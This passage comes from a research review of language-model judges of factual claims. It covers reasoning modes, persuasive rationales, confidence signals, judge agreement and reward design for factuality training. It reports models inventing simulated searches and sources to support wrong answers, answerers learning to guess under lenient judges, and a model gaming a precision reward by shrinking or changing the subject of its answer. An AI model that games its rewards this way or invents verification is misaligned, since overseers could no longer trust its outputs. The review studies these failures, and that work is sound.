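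Wang and colleagues also tested written reasoning on single answers. This table shows F1 averaged over altered and original answers. The prompts for both columns include worked examples, so the columns differ only in whether the judge reasons step by step.

| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.455 | 0.432 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.561 | 0.517 |
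| Gemma-3-12B | 0.629 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.704 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.416 | 0.463 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.412 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.653 | 0.644 |

All four Gemma models were less accurate with reasoning switched on. The two small Llama models improved, but their verdicts were close to guesses with or without it. None of these models had the extensive reasoning training that Qwen3 has, so they may reason badly. Calderon and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemma3 when it answered questions.

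Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to missing knowledge, and another of their tests supports this. They marked the false term in an answer so that the model only had to replace it, and GPT-4o restored the original term just 28% of the time. However, the test required an exact match, so it counted acceptable synonyms as failures, and a judge that can't supply the right term may still recognize a wrong one.

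### Choosing when to reason

If reasoning helps with some items and hurts with others, a judge might do better by reasoning only when it needs to. The simplest way to decide when is to ask the judge. Zhang and colleagues showed each of three Qwen3 judges a question and two responses, then asked whether it needed its reasoning mode to choose between them. All three answered yes more than 99% of the time, so their accuracy and compute use were almost the same as if they had always used reasoning.

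Zhang and colleagues then trained a small program, called a router, to choose when to use reasoning. It reads a numerical summary of the question and both responses, and learns from past items on which reasoning changed the outcome. One test paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge with a version of it trained to reason. Always using the reasoning version gave 79.9% accuracy and took 4.1 times the baseline computation, while the router reached 80.9% with 2.9 times the baseline.

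The extra point, though small, means that reasoning must have made some verdicts wrong, because a router can beat constant reasoning only if the plain judge is more accurate on the items routed to it. The text of those items must also have contained some clue that reasoning would lead to an error. The results don't show how many of those items were factual.

Xue and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty instead. Their system generates five quick responses without reasoning. If at least four agree, it accepts their answer; otherwise, it reasons at length. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the system skipped long reasoning 58% of the time and reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 75.2% when it reasoned about every problem. The accuracy figures appear to measure how often it solved the problems, so they are evidence about answering more than judging.

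The method fits factual verdicts less well. Disagreement among quick responses suggests that a model is uncertain, but it doesn't show whether the fact is stored and hard to recall or missing altogether. If the fact is missing, longer reasoning is wasted. Quick responses can also agree and be wrong. If a judge has strongly encoded the false claim that Schmidhuber won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, it would give the same wrong verdict all five times.

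Verdicts also have fewer possible values than answers. If a judge doesn't know which of 100 people won an award, five guesses will rarely match. But if it guesses at random between A and B, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of five verdicts will match. A system that applied the same rule to pairwise verdicts would therefore accept more than a third of these guesses without further reasoning. Taking more samples would lower that share but also reduce the savings.

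### Three explanations for a small gain

Suppose that reasoning leaves a judge's accuracy on factual claims almost unchanged. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **No headroom.** The judge already gets nearly all the verdicts right.
- **No knowledge.** The judge lacks the facts, so longer reasoning can't improve its guesses.
- **Harm cancelling benefit.** Reasoning corrects some verdicts and spoils about as many others.

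The remedy depends on why reasoning fails to raise accuracy. If the judge has no room to improve, skipping long reasoning saves money. If it lacks the knowledge, it needs a source of facts. If reasoning introduces about as many errors as it corrects, a better router or better training could keep the corrections and avoid the new errors.

The overall gain can't separate them, because it is only a difference between two shares:

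$$\text{gain} = P(\text{only the reasoning verdict is right}) - P(\text{only the short verdict is right})$$

These invented results all give a gain of zero:

| Per 100 claims | Both right | Only reasoning right | Only short right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No headroom | 96 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No knowledge | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Harm cancelling benefit | 65 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Even the full table from one run can't distinguish real harm and benefit from random changes. A judge that decides by coin toss in both modes will appear to gain on about a quarter of the claims and lose on another quarter, although reasoning had no effect.

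A judge that reaches the same verdict with short and long reasoning may still have plenty of room to improve, because both verdicts can be wrong. Both modes may rely on the same false information, or favor the longer response whenever the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that the two modes usually led to the same verdict on factual recall and concise questions, and concluded that this left little room for improvement. That conclusion holds if the shared verdicts are correct.

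All three explanations probably apply, depending on how well known the fact is. In the Qwen3 experiment, results with and without reasoning differed less in larger models, because larger judges were already more accurate without long reasoning. ReFACT gives some evidence of missing knowledge, and the router's extra point shows that reasoning sometimes reduces accuracy. But none of these studies first checked which facts its judges had stored, so their results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

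### How to tell them apart

An experiment could separate the explanations by measuring what a judge knows before testing how it judges. It would need a hybrid model and several thousand short claims, half true and half false, labeled from documents rather than by other language models. The false claims should match the true ones in length and style.

Researchers would first use the tests that Calderon and colleagues developed to sort the facts into those the judge recalls at once, those it has stored but doesn't recall, and those it hasn't stored. They would also include claims about invented people and places, which the judge can't have learned, and randomly decide which of those claims count as true.

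The judge would then assess every claim in four ways: with a verdict alone, after a short explanation, after long reasoning, and after meaningless filler as long as that reasoning. Comparing the first two would show how much a short explanation helps, which the Qwen3 experiment couldn't measure. The filler would show how much of any gain comes from extra computation. Repeating each verdict at least 20 times would separate stable changes from random ones.

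As a final check, the researchers would repeat the test with the relevant fact stated in the prompt. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Facts where it should apply | Repeated verdicts | Effect of stating the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No headroom | Recalled at once | Right nearly every time in both modes | Almost none |
| No knowledge | Absent | False acceptance and false rejection rates add up to about 100% in both modes | Large improvement in both modes |
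| Harm cancelling benefit | Mostly stored but not recalled | Some claims change from mostly right to mostly wrong, others the reverse | Fewer losses if faulty recall caused them; little change if the judge misuses facts it has |

The invented facts also provide a check on the test itself. If the judge's two error rates on them add up to much less than 100%, it must be using clues in the wording of the claims.

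The results should give the two error rates separately for every mode. If reasoning only made a judge more lenient, its accuracy might not change, and this could be mistaken for the harms of reasoning cancelling out its benefits.

A test like this needs more claims than existing benchmarks offer. If exactly one mode, reasoning on or reasoning off, is right on a fifth of the claims, measuring the gain to within 2 percentage points takes about 1,900 claims for each group of facts. WikiProfile could supply many of the facts, and researchers could turn its wrong multiple-choice options into false claims. A small hybrid model such as Qwen3-1.7B would suit the test because it probably lacks many facts that large models have stored, and it is small enough to run thousands of times.

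## How confident rationales lead judges to accept false claims

A rationale is the written argument for an answer or a verdict. The answerer may include one with its answer, or the judge may write one before its verdict, as the Qwen3 judge did on the tuning-fork question. In both cases, the rationale can make a false claim look as if it has been checked, and a judge without sources can test that rationale only against its own memory.

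### When the answer comes with its reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how reading the answerer's reasoning affects a judge's verdict in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 500 questions from each dataset, writing out their reasoning first. Up to ten judges then assessed each answer twice, once on its own and once with the reasoning attached. The judges could reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct, or "uncertain" if not. Since they wrote no reasoning of their own, any change in their verdicts came from the answerer's reasoning.

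The paper defines "overconfidence" as the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but it reports overconfidence as a share of all answers. The reported figure, the judge's accuracy, and the share of answers that were correct but rejected add up to 100%. On Natural Questions, 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the same model judged them without seeing the reasoning, its reported overconfidence was 38.2%. Dividing that by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong gives a false acceptance rate of about 50%.

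The table converts all the figures in this way. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its reasoning. The last column estimates each judge's accuracy if half of the answers were correct, calculated as 100% minus the average of its two error rates.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% |
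| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 80% | 5% → 6% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 68% → 60% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 78% → 64% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% |

The four weaker judges all accepted more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Qwen3-8B ended up close to guessing. It accepted nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers it had first rejected, and these reversals made up 34% of all the answers. It again accepted a similar share of the wrong answers it had accepted the first time. Its first verdict on a wrong answer therefore had almost no effect on its second, and whatever memory had led it to reject some of them no longer made a difference.

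One question asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Qwen3-8B's reasoning first placed the song on *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then raised the possibility that the girl was a fan, gave the name Amanda Kessel, and described Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band. Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges accept reasoning like this because it stays coherent after an early mistake.

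Accepting more answers can look like better judging when most of the answers are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Seeing the reasoning led the model, as a judge, to accept 99% of them, and its accuracy rose from 75% to 95%. On Natural Questions, where most answers were wrong, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 58% to 33%. Its accuracy also fell, from 68% to 58%, on a set of 140 competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where accepting more answers does not by itself raise accuracy.

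The size of the effect also depends on the questions. In a separate run on Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B answered 36.6% of questions correctly, its false acceptance rate for its own answers rose only from 42% to 49%. The model also accepted 49% of its wrong answers when it answered and judged in the same response, so it made little difference whether it was judging its own work or reading the reasoning as an outside judge.

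### What makes reasoning persuasive

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The inserted text was true, but it interrupted the flow. In other versions they made some of it false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They did this on another set of Natural Questions items, for which 44.8% of the answers were correct. These are the shares of all answers, right or wrong, that four of the judges accepted:

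| Judge | Answer alone | With reasoning | True insertions at the start | True insertions at the end | One false insertion, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 91% | 61% | 86% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% | 18% | 39% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 24% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

When true but irrelevant sentences were inserted at the start, GPT-4o accepted so few answers that it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected about 98% of them. The judges seem to have assessed the state of the reasoning, although their task was to assess the answer. A stray passage about the Earth's orbit may be a fair sign that the answerer malfunctioned, but it has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

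Inserting statements lowered acceptance more than making them false did. One false statement lowered GPT-4o's acceptance by another five points and Qwen3-8B's by another two. Further errors had no consistent effect, but the test of this is flawed because, in the prompts as printed, the version labelled as entirely wrong contains fewer false statements than the version before it.

These false statements were also easy to catch, since any of the judges would be able to recall how long a year is. The false statement in the Green Day example is about a particular song, and the one in the award example would be about a list of winners that few models can recall. A judge that reliably detects the error in a claim that a year has 100 days may still accept an invented list of award winners.

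### Rationales as evidence

However, a rationale is evidence, and a competent judge should use it. If a rationale places "21 Guns" on the wrong album, a judge that remembers the right one has a reason to distrust the name that follows. *Thinking to Recall* found that reasoning with false intermediate facts led to a correct answer less often, so a false fact in a rationale is some evidence against the answer.

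The three strongest judges partly fit this pattern. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, its false acceptance rate halved, and its estimated accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers rose by about three points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the actual answers rose from 76% to 84%. It switched from accepting to rejecting a wrong answer in 16.6% of all cases, and from rejecting to accepting one in only 0.6%.

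But Claude also rejected 44% of the correct answers after reading the reasoning, up from 9%. Its overall accuracy improved because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favours a strict judge. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. The reasoning also raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 49% to 69%, which is useful to anyone who only wants a clean set of accepted answers and doesn't mind losing nearly half of the correct ones. Some of those rejections may reflect uncertainty, because the prompt gave the judges no way to separate "this is wrong" from "I can't tell".

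The reply is weakest when the answerer is a better writer. This table shows how the strong judges' false acceptance rates on Natural Questions changed when they saw reasoning by each of the four answerers:

| Answers written by | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% → 29% | 45% → 23% | 29% → 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% → 37% | 49% → 50% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 38% | 48% → 39% | 2% → 2% |
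| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 18% → 94% | 12% → 63% |

(One printed figure for Claude on Qwen3-14B's answers doesn't fit the rest of its row, so the table uses the value that the other figures imply.)

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge that read it. Claude judged 90% of DeepSeek's answers correctly without the reasoning, but only 56% with it. The judges rejected most of DeepSeek's wrong answers when they saw them alone, so they can't already have shared its errors. They had some usable knowledge but failed to apply it after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when its conclusion is wrong, but they didn't compare the texts to check.

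The Claude results need some caution. Without seeing any reasoning, Claude rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, but 64% of Qwen3-14B's and 71% of Qwen3-32B's. It's hard to see why it would reject so many more correct answers from a slightly better model when the answers are only a few words long. Its false acceptance rates in the two middle rows are low because it rejected most answers, right or wrong. GPT-4o was steadier, and it became more lenient with three of the four answerers when shown their reasoning.

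### When the judge writes the reasons itself

A judge that writes its own critique might resist a persuasive answer, because it can work through the problem before grading. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it still failed in six cases, and its working often repeated a mistake from the answers it was grading. Failures fell to three when GPT-4 first solved each problem without seeing the answers and then used its solution as a reference for grading.

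The test is tiny and the model is old, but the result is relevant to current designs. Under RM-R1's prompt, the judge also writes its own solution with the candidate answers in view. Hiding them would prevent them from influencing that solution. For a factual question, though, the judge would have to recall the answer unaided, which is harder than recognizing it.

Tests of models answering questions give better evidence about self-written reasoning. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave 14 reasoning models 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, without access to outside sources. FRAMES questions often combine several facts. For example, one asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The researchers lengthened the reasoning by raising an effort setting, allowing more tokens,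 or adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on either set. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. Longer reasoning did help Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, whose smallest token budgets had cut their reasoning off midway.

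The number of wrong answers did change with longer reasoning. The paper's hallucination ratio is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, so declining to answer lowers it. On SimpleQA, the ratio rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Two models improved on both sets. On SimpleQA, Grok-3 mini's ratio fell by about 4 points, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell by over 12.

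Both changes came mostly from shifts in how willing the models were to answer. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA, 95% were to questions it had declined at low effort. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier mistake by thinking longer, it declined to answer. Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b more willing to answer and Grok-3 mini less willing, but it added few correct answers.

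This doesn't make reasoning useless for facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng also compared some reasoning with little or none, and their figures give the share of attempted answers that were correct on SimpleQA:

| Model | Questions attempted | Attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% → 56% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 63% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% → 71% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% → 72% | 38% → 36% |
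| Qwen3-8B | 81% → 33% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% → 37% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5 answered more questions and got far more of them right, which fits the recall benefits the hybrid models showed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered many more questions, but its attempts were about as unreliable as before, so its greater readiness to answer was not a sign of knowledge.

### How a guess turns into a memory

gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). At low effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it began just as unsure, trying 2008 and 2004 before suggesting "maybe in 2005". Later it wrote that it recalled reading about a 2005 award. It then cited AAAI's 2005 list of fellows as including him, though it could not open the list. It answered 2005, which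 was wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced something similar when asked about the bond on which Jeffrey Epstein left jail in July 2006. With 256 tokens for reasoning, it ran out of tokens and declined to answer. With 512, its reasoning described a simulated search in which CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all gave $2 million. The correct figure is $3,000. A critique like that would look verified to anyone who didn't know the model had no search tool.

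Zhao, Hooi and Ng call this confirmation bias, the tendency to find or invent support for what one already believes. To look for it across many questions, they measured how far into gpt-oss-20b's reasoning its final answer first appeared when that answer was wrong. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort, 29.9% at medium and 17.2% at high. On FRAMES, it first appeared 68.2% of the way through at low effort and 26.3% at high.

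These positions are shares of the total length, and the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long. If these cases are typical in length, the model first named the wrong answer after about three times as many tokens at high effort, so it didn't commit sooner. It then wrote roughly 12 times as much, which left much more room to invent support for the answer.

The measurements don't establish that the extra text caused the confidence. The reported positions cover only wrong answers, and a model that correctly remembered a date early on and spent the rest of its reasoning double-checking it would produce the same pattern without being biased. The invented lists and newspapers are stronger evidence, but they come from individual examples.

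### From answerers to judges

The confidence that makes an answerer more willing to answer would make a judge more willing to accept claims only if the judge starts out inclined to reject them when unsure, as an answerer told to be careful starts out inclined to decline. A pairwise judge has no such default because it must choose A or B, so extra confidence could only make its critique sound firmer or switch its choice from one candidate to the other.

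The judge's invented support would also have to favour the answer it was judging. That seems likely when it judges a single answer, because the answer is in the prompt before the reasoning starts, and GPT-4 copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. But a judge that associates the Rosenblatt Award with neural networks could come up with Schmidhuber on its own, invent an announcement naming him, and reject the correct answer, Sugeno. The same bias would then increase false rejections.

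Finally, the judge would have to be unable to recognize the fact. If seeing "Sugeno" is enough for the judge to recall the fact, longer reasoning is less likely to lead it to the wrong verdict. If the fact isn't in the judge's memory, the information ceiling means that reasoning can change the verdict but can't improve it.

Tu and colleagues didn't let their judges reason before the verdict, citing the computation required, so their study can't show whether a judge's own invented rationale would mislead it. Their results and those from the answering models do suggest that it could, since a model that accepts an invented rationale from another model has no obvious protection against one it wrote itself.

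### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

If a judge could detect when it was guessing, it could ignore its own rationale on those items. One possible signal is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this probability reveals some mistakes but not others.

Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed 12,293 factual sentences. When a model wrote that Brenda Johnston, a little-known woman, was born in Portland, it was guessing, with nothing stored about her. But a model that writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, is drawing on a real and strong association, since his name often appears near Chicago's.

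To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model from using the subject's name at the point where it produced the answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association. By this test, associations drove 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors.

A randomly chosen correct answer from Llama had a higher probability than an unassociated error 86% of the time, but a higher probability than an associated error only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations did somewhat better on associated errors, reaching 69% at best. After Llama was trained to decline on unassociated errors, it declined on 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly.

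The sorting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it picks out errors in which the subject's name strongly influenced the prediction, and the model was likely most confident in those. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's total. Across all its errors in their actual proportions, probability would still favour the correct answer about 80% of the time, so it is a useful signal, though systematically less reliable on associated errors.

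Confident mistakes are more common for famous subjects. For the least-viewed subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Low confidence can therefore expose many guesses about obscure people, but a confident mistake about a famous person looks just like knowledge. Schmidhuber's supposed award is a mistake of this kind if the judge strongly associates his name with neural networks.

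Cheang and colleagues tested models' answers rather than verdicts and didn't ask the models to state their confidence in words, so a judge's confidence in a verdict could behave differently. The Volvo B58 example gives little reason for optimism, though, because Gemma-2-9B was equally confident in the right company and the wrong one.

Larger models still often guess when they lack the answer to a factual question. In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured how often this happens. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra guessed this often even though it had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. The test measures answering questions rather than judging claims, but it gives no reason to treat a fluent, definite verdict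 from a leading model as a sign that the model has the fact.

### Agreement as a sign of knowledge

Developers who don't want to rely on one confident judge can ask it several times or ask several judges. Repeating a question helps identify guesses when a model is answering questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng had five models answer each question 15 times and took the most common response. Accuracy barely changed for most of the models, but all five gave fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 56% to 97% of the wrong answers that disappeared became "I don't know".

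Voting works when guesses scatter over many names and "I don't know" gets the most votes. It works less well on associated errors, which a model tends to repeat. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods also did poorly on these errors.

Asking several models is safer only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right about 70% of claims. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. If all three rely on the same misleading cue, they always agree, and their unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees only the verdicts might think the second panel is more reliable because it agrees more often.

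*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which leading judges may have relied on the same cue. The task was to write an investor pitch for an education company in China after 2021. The response projected fast growth in after-school tutoring. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all scored it above 9 out of 10, praising its formatting and confident projections. None mentioned that a 2021 Chinese policy had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren.

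The researchers then had each judge write down relevant facts from memory before seeing the response, list the biases it might fall into, and draw up its own rubric. The judges now mentioned the policy without being given any document. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The models had already learned about the policy, but their ordinary critiques hadn't used it. This supports reasoning, provided that the judge recalls the facts before it reads the persuasive text. The lower scores weren't necessarily fairer, however. Gemini credited the pitch with turning the policy to the company's advantage, which suggests that the response did address the policy, and the study had no human scores for comparison.

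Across 100 writing tasks, the new procedure lowered the correlation between judges' scores from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's responses and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement rested largely on surface features. But part of the drop must come from judges writing their own rubrics, since they are then no longer scoring the same things. In a related test, giving judges the same five headings, with no other shared content, more than doubled their agreement. This supports the narrower conclusion that judges can agree because they share a rubric structure.

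*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) gives firmer evidence by comparing 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks covering eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as the raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58% to 66% as much as the raters agreed with each other. Combining judges moved the scores closer to the judges' shared view but no closer to the raters' view. The gap between judge-human and human-human agreement mostly closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

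When judges can verify the answer, their agreement should mean more for a factual claim than for a matter of style. If none of them has stored information about the 2010 award, a unanimous vote for Schmidhuber reflects only what they all associate with his name.

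## Training on verdicts from memory, and what outside evidence changes

A wrong verdict in an evaluation distorts one score, but in training it also changes the answering model, which can learn to write false claims that its judge misses. This effect is easiest to see when the model must choose between guessing and answering "I don't know".

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on a set of obscure questions. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a rejected answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.3. With a perfect judge, guessing earns 0.2 on average, which is less than abstaining earns, so training teaches the model to abstain.

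Now suppose the judge works from memory and accepts 84.5% of right answers and 49.7% of wrong ones. A guess is then worth

$$0.2 \times 0.845 + 0.8 \times 0.497 \approx 0.57$$

That is nearly twice the reward for abstaining, and about 70% of it comes from wrong answers. The same training now teaches the model to guess. The two acceptance rates come from an experiment by Tu and colleagues in which Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to Natural Questions. The rest of the example is assumed, including that these rates would hold on more obscure questions.

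More generally, let $p$ be the model's chance of being right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $f$ its false acceptance rate, and $a$ the reward for abstaining. Guessing pays when

$$f + p(t - f) > a$$

A model with no chance of being right still gets an expected reward of $f$ by guessing. If $f$ is above $a$, as 0.497 is above 0.3, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however unlikely the model is to be right. The table applies the formula to two judges from the same experiment, each with and without access to the answerer's reasoning.

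| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Worth of a guess at 20% | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer alone | 84.5% | 49.7% | 0.57 | Any chance |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 96% | 86% | 0.88 | Any chance |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer alone | 91% | 29% | 0.41 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 56% | 8% | 0.17 | 46% |

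Developers could raise the reward for abstaining. With Qwen3-8B judging answers alone, a reward of about 0.60 would restore the 30% threshold, but that figure is right for only one pair of error rates. If the judge also saw the answerer's reasoning, a guess would be worth 0.88 and the model would go back to guessing. A strict judge causes the opposite problem. Under Claude's verdicts with the reasoning shown, a model would withhold answers that have a 40% chance of being right, even though a perfect judge would have rewarded it for giving them.

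### Why the errors don't average out

There is a good argument that training can tolerate a lenient judge. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and answers that earn more than the group's average become more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors by automatic checkers, explain what this does to false acceptances. A wrong answer earns $f$ on average and a right one earns $f + (t - f)$. Since $f$ is in both, subtracting the group's average removes it. What remains is the difference

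$$J = t - f$$

For Qwen3-8B, $J$ is about 0.35, so right answers still score higher than wrong ones, by about a third of the margin a perfect judge would give them.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO mathematically and find that wrong answers die out whenever $J$ is positive, with reward errors only slowing the process. At $J = 0$ the trained model drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards, the switch from learning to unlearning came at $J = 0$, as predicted.

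Another coding experiment, reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), used almost the same error rates as the judge in the example. A checker that randomly rejected 15% of correct programs and accepted 50% of wrong ones led to a peak test score of 0.886, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5%. Coin-toss verdicts still gave 0.781, so the range is narrow, and most settings were run only once.

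This tolerance covers the choice between right and wrong answers. It doesn't extend to abstaining, because "I don't know" earns a fixed 0.3 with no $f$ in it to cancel. Take a group of ten responses to one question, with one right answer, four wrong ones and five abstentions. These are their average rewards relative to the group's:

| Response | Perfect judge | Judge working from memory |
|---|---|---|
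| Right answer | +0.75 | +0.41 |
| Wrong answer | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| "I don't know" | +0.05 | −0.13 |

The second judge scores even wrong answers above the average, so training makes them more likely and abstentions less likely. Once the abstentions are gone, the group contains only right and wrong answers, and training starts to favour the right ones again. But in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training can't make an answer more likely if the answerer never writes it. If the fact isn't in the answerer's weights, the answerer learns only to guess.

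$J$ also varies widely between facts, even when it is 0.35 overall. If a fact is absent from the judge's weights and the answer offers no other clue, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so $J$ is zero. If it accepts half of them, any name earns 0.5 on average, and the reward favours giving a name over abstaining but doesn't favour the correct name. When the judge misremembers a fact, $J$ can be negative. For example, a judge that confidently links the Rosenblatt Award to Schmidhuber would train the model to answer "Schmidhuber".

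The coding experiments avoided this problem because their errors were random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

A persuasive rationale could well be such a trigger. Even strong judges accepted most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers after reading its reasoning. If a developer showed the judge the answerer's reasoning, training would favour whatever style of reasoning got wrong answers accepted. This is a prediction from the error rates, because Tu and colleagues measured verdicts but didn't train a model on them.

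### Rewards that check a source

The simplest remedy is to train on questions whose answers are already known. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model with rewards based on whether its answers were correct. During training, some of its attempts began with the opening words of another model's direct answer. The model learned to answer first and reconsider afterwards, and its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 18.9% to 28.3%. The experiment tested answering questions rather than judging claims, but it shows that reinforcement learning can improve factual recall when the verdicts used as rewards are correct.

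A long answer to an open question has no answer key. For these, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward on web search. An automatic checker called VeriScore splits a response into separate claims, searches Google for each, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The natural score is factual precision, the share of claims with support. If $F$ of $T$ claims have support, the reward uses a slightly adjusted version:

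$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{F}{T+1}$$

This reward restores the incentive to leave out doubtful claims, which a lenient judge removes. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported exceeds the current score. An answer with seven supported claims out of nine scores 0.7, so adding a claim with a 60% chance of support would lower the expected score.

A model can game the same incentive. It can improve its precision by saying less, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty, or by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said that Wildes was an immigration lawyer, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

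Chen and colleagues therefore added two terms. One rewards detail, and the other asks a language model whether the response is better than one from a fixed reference model:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference response}]$$

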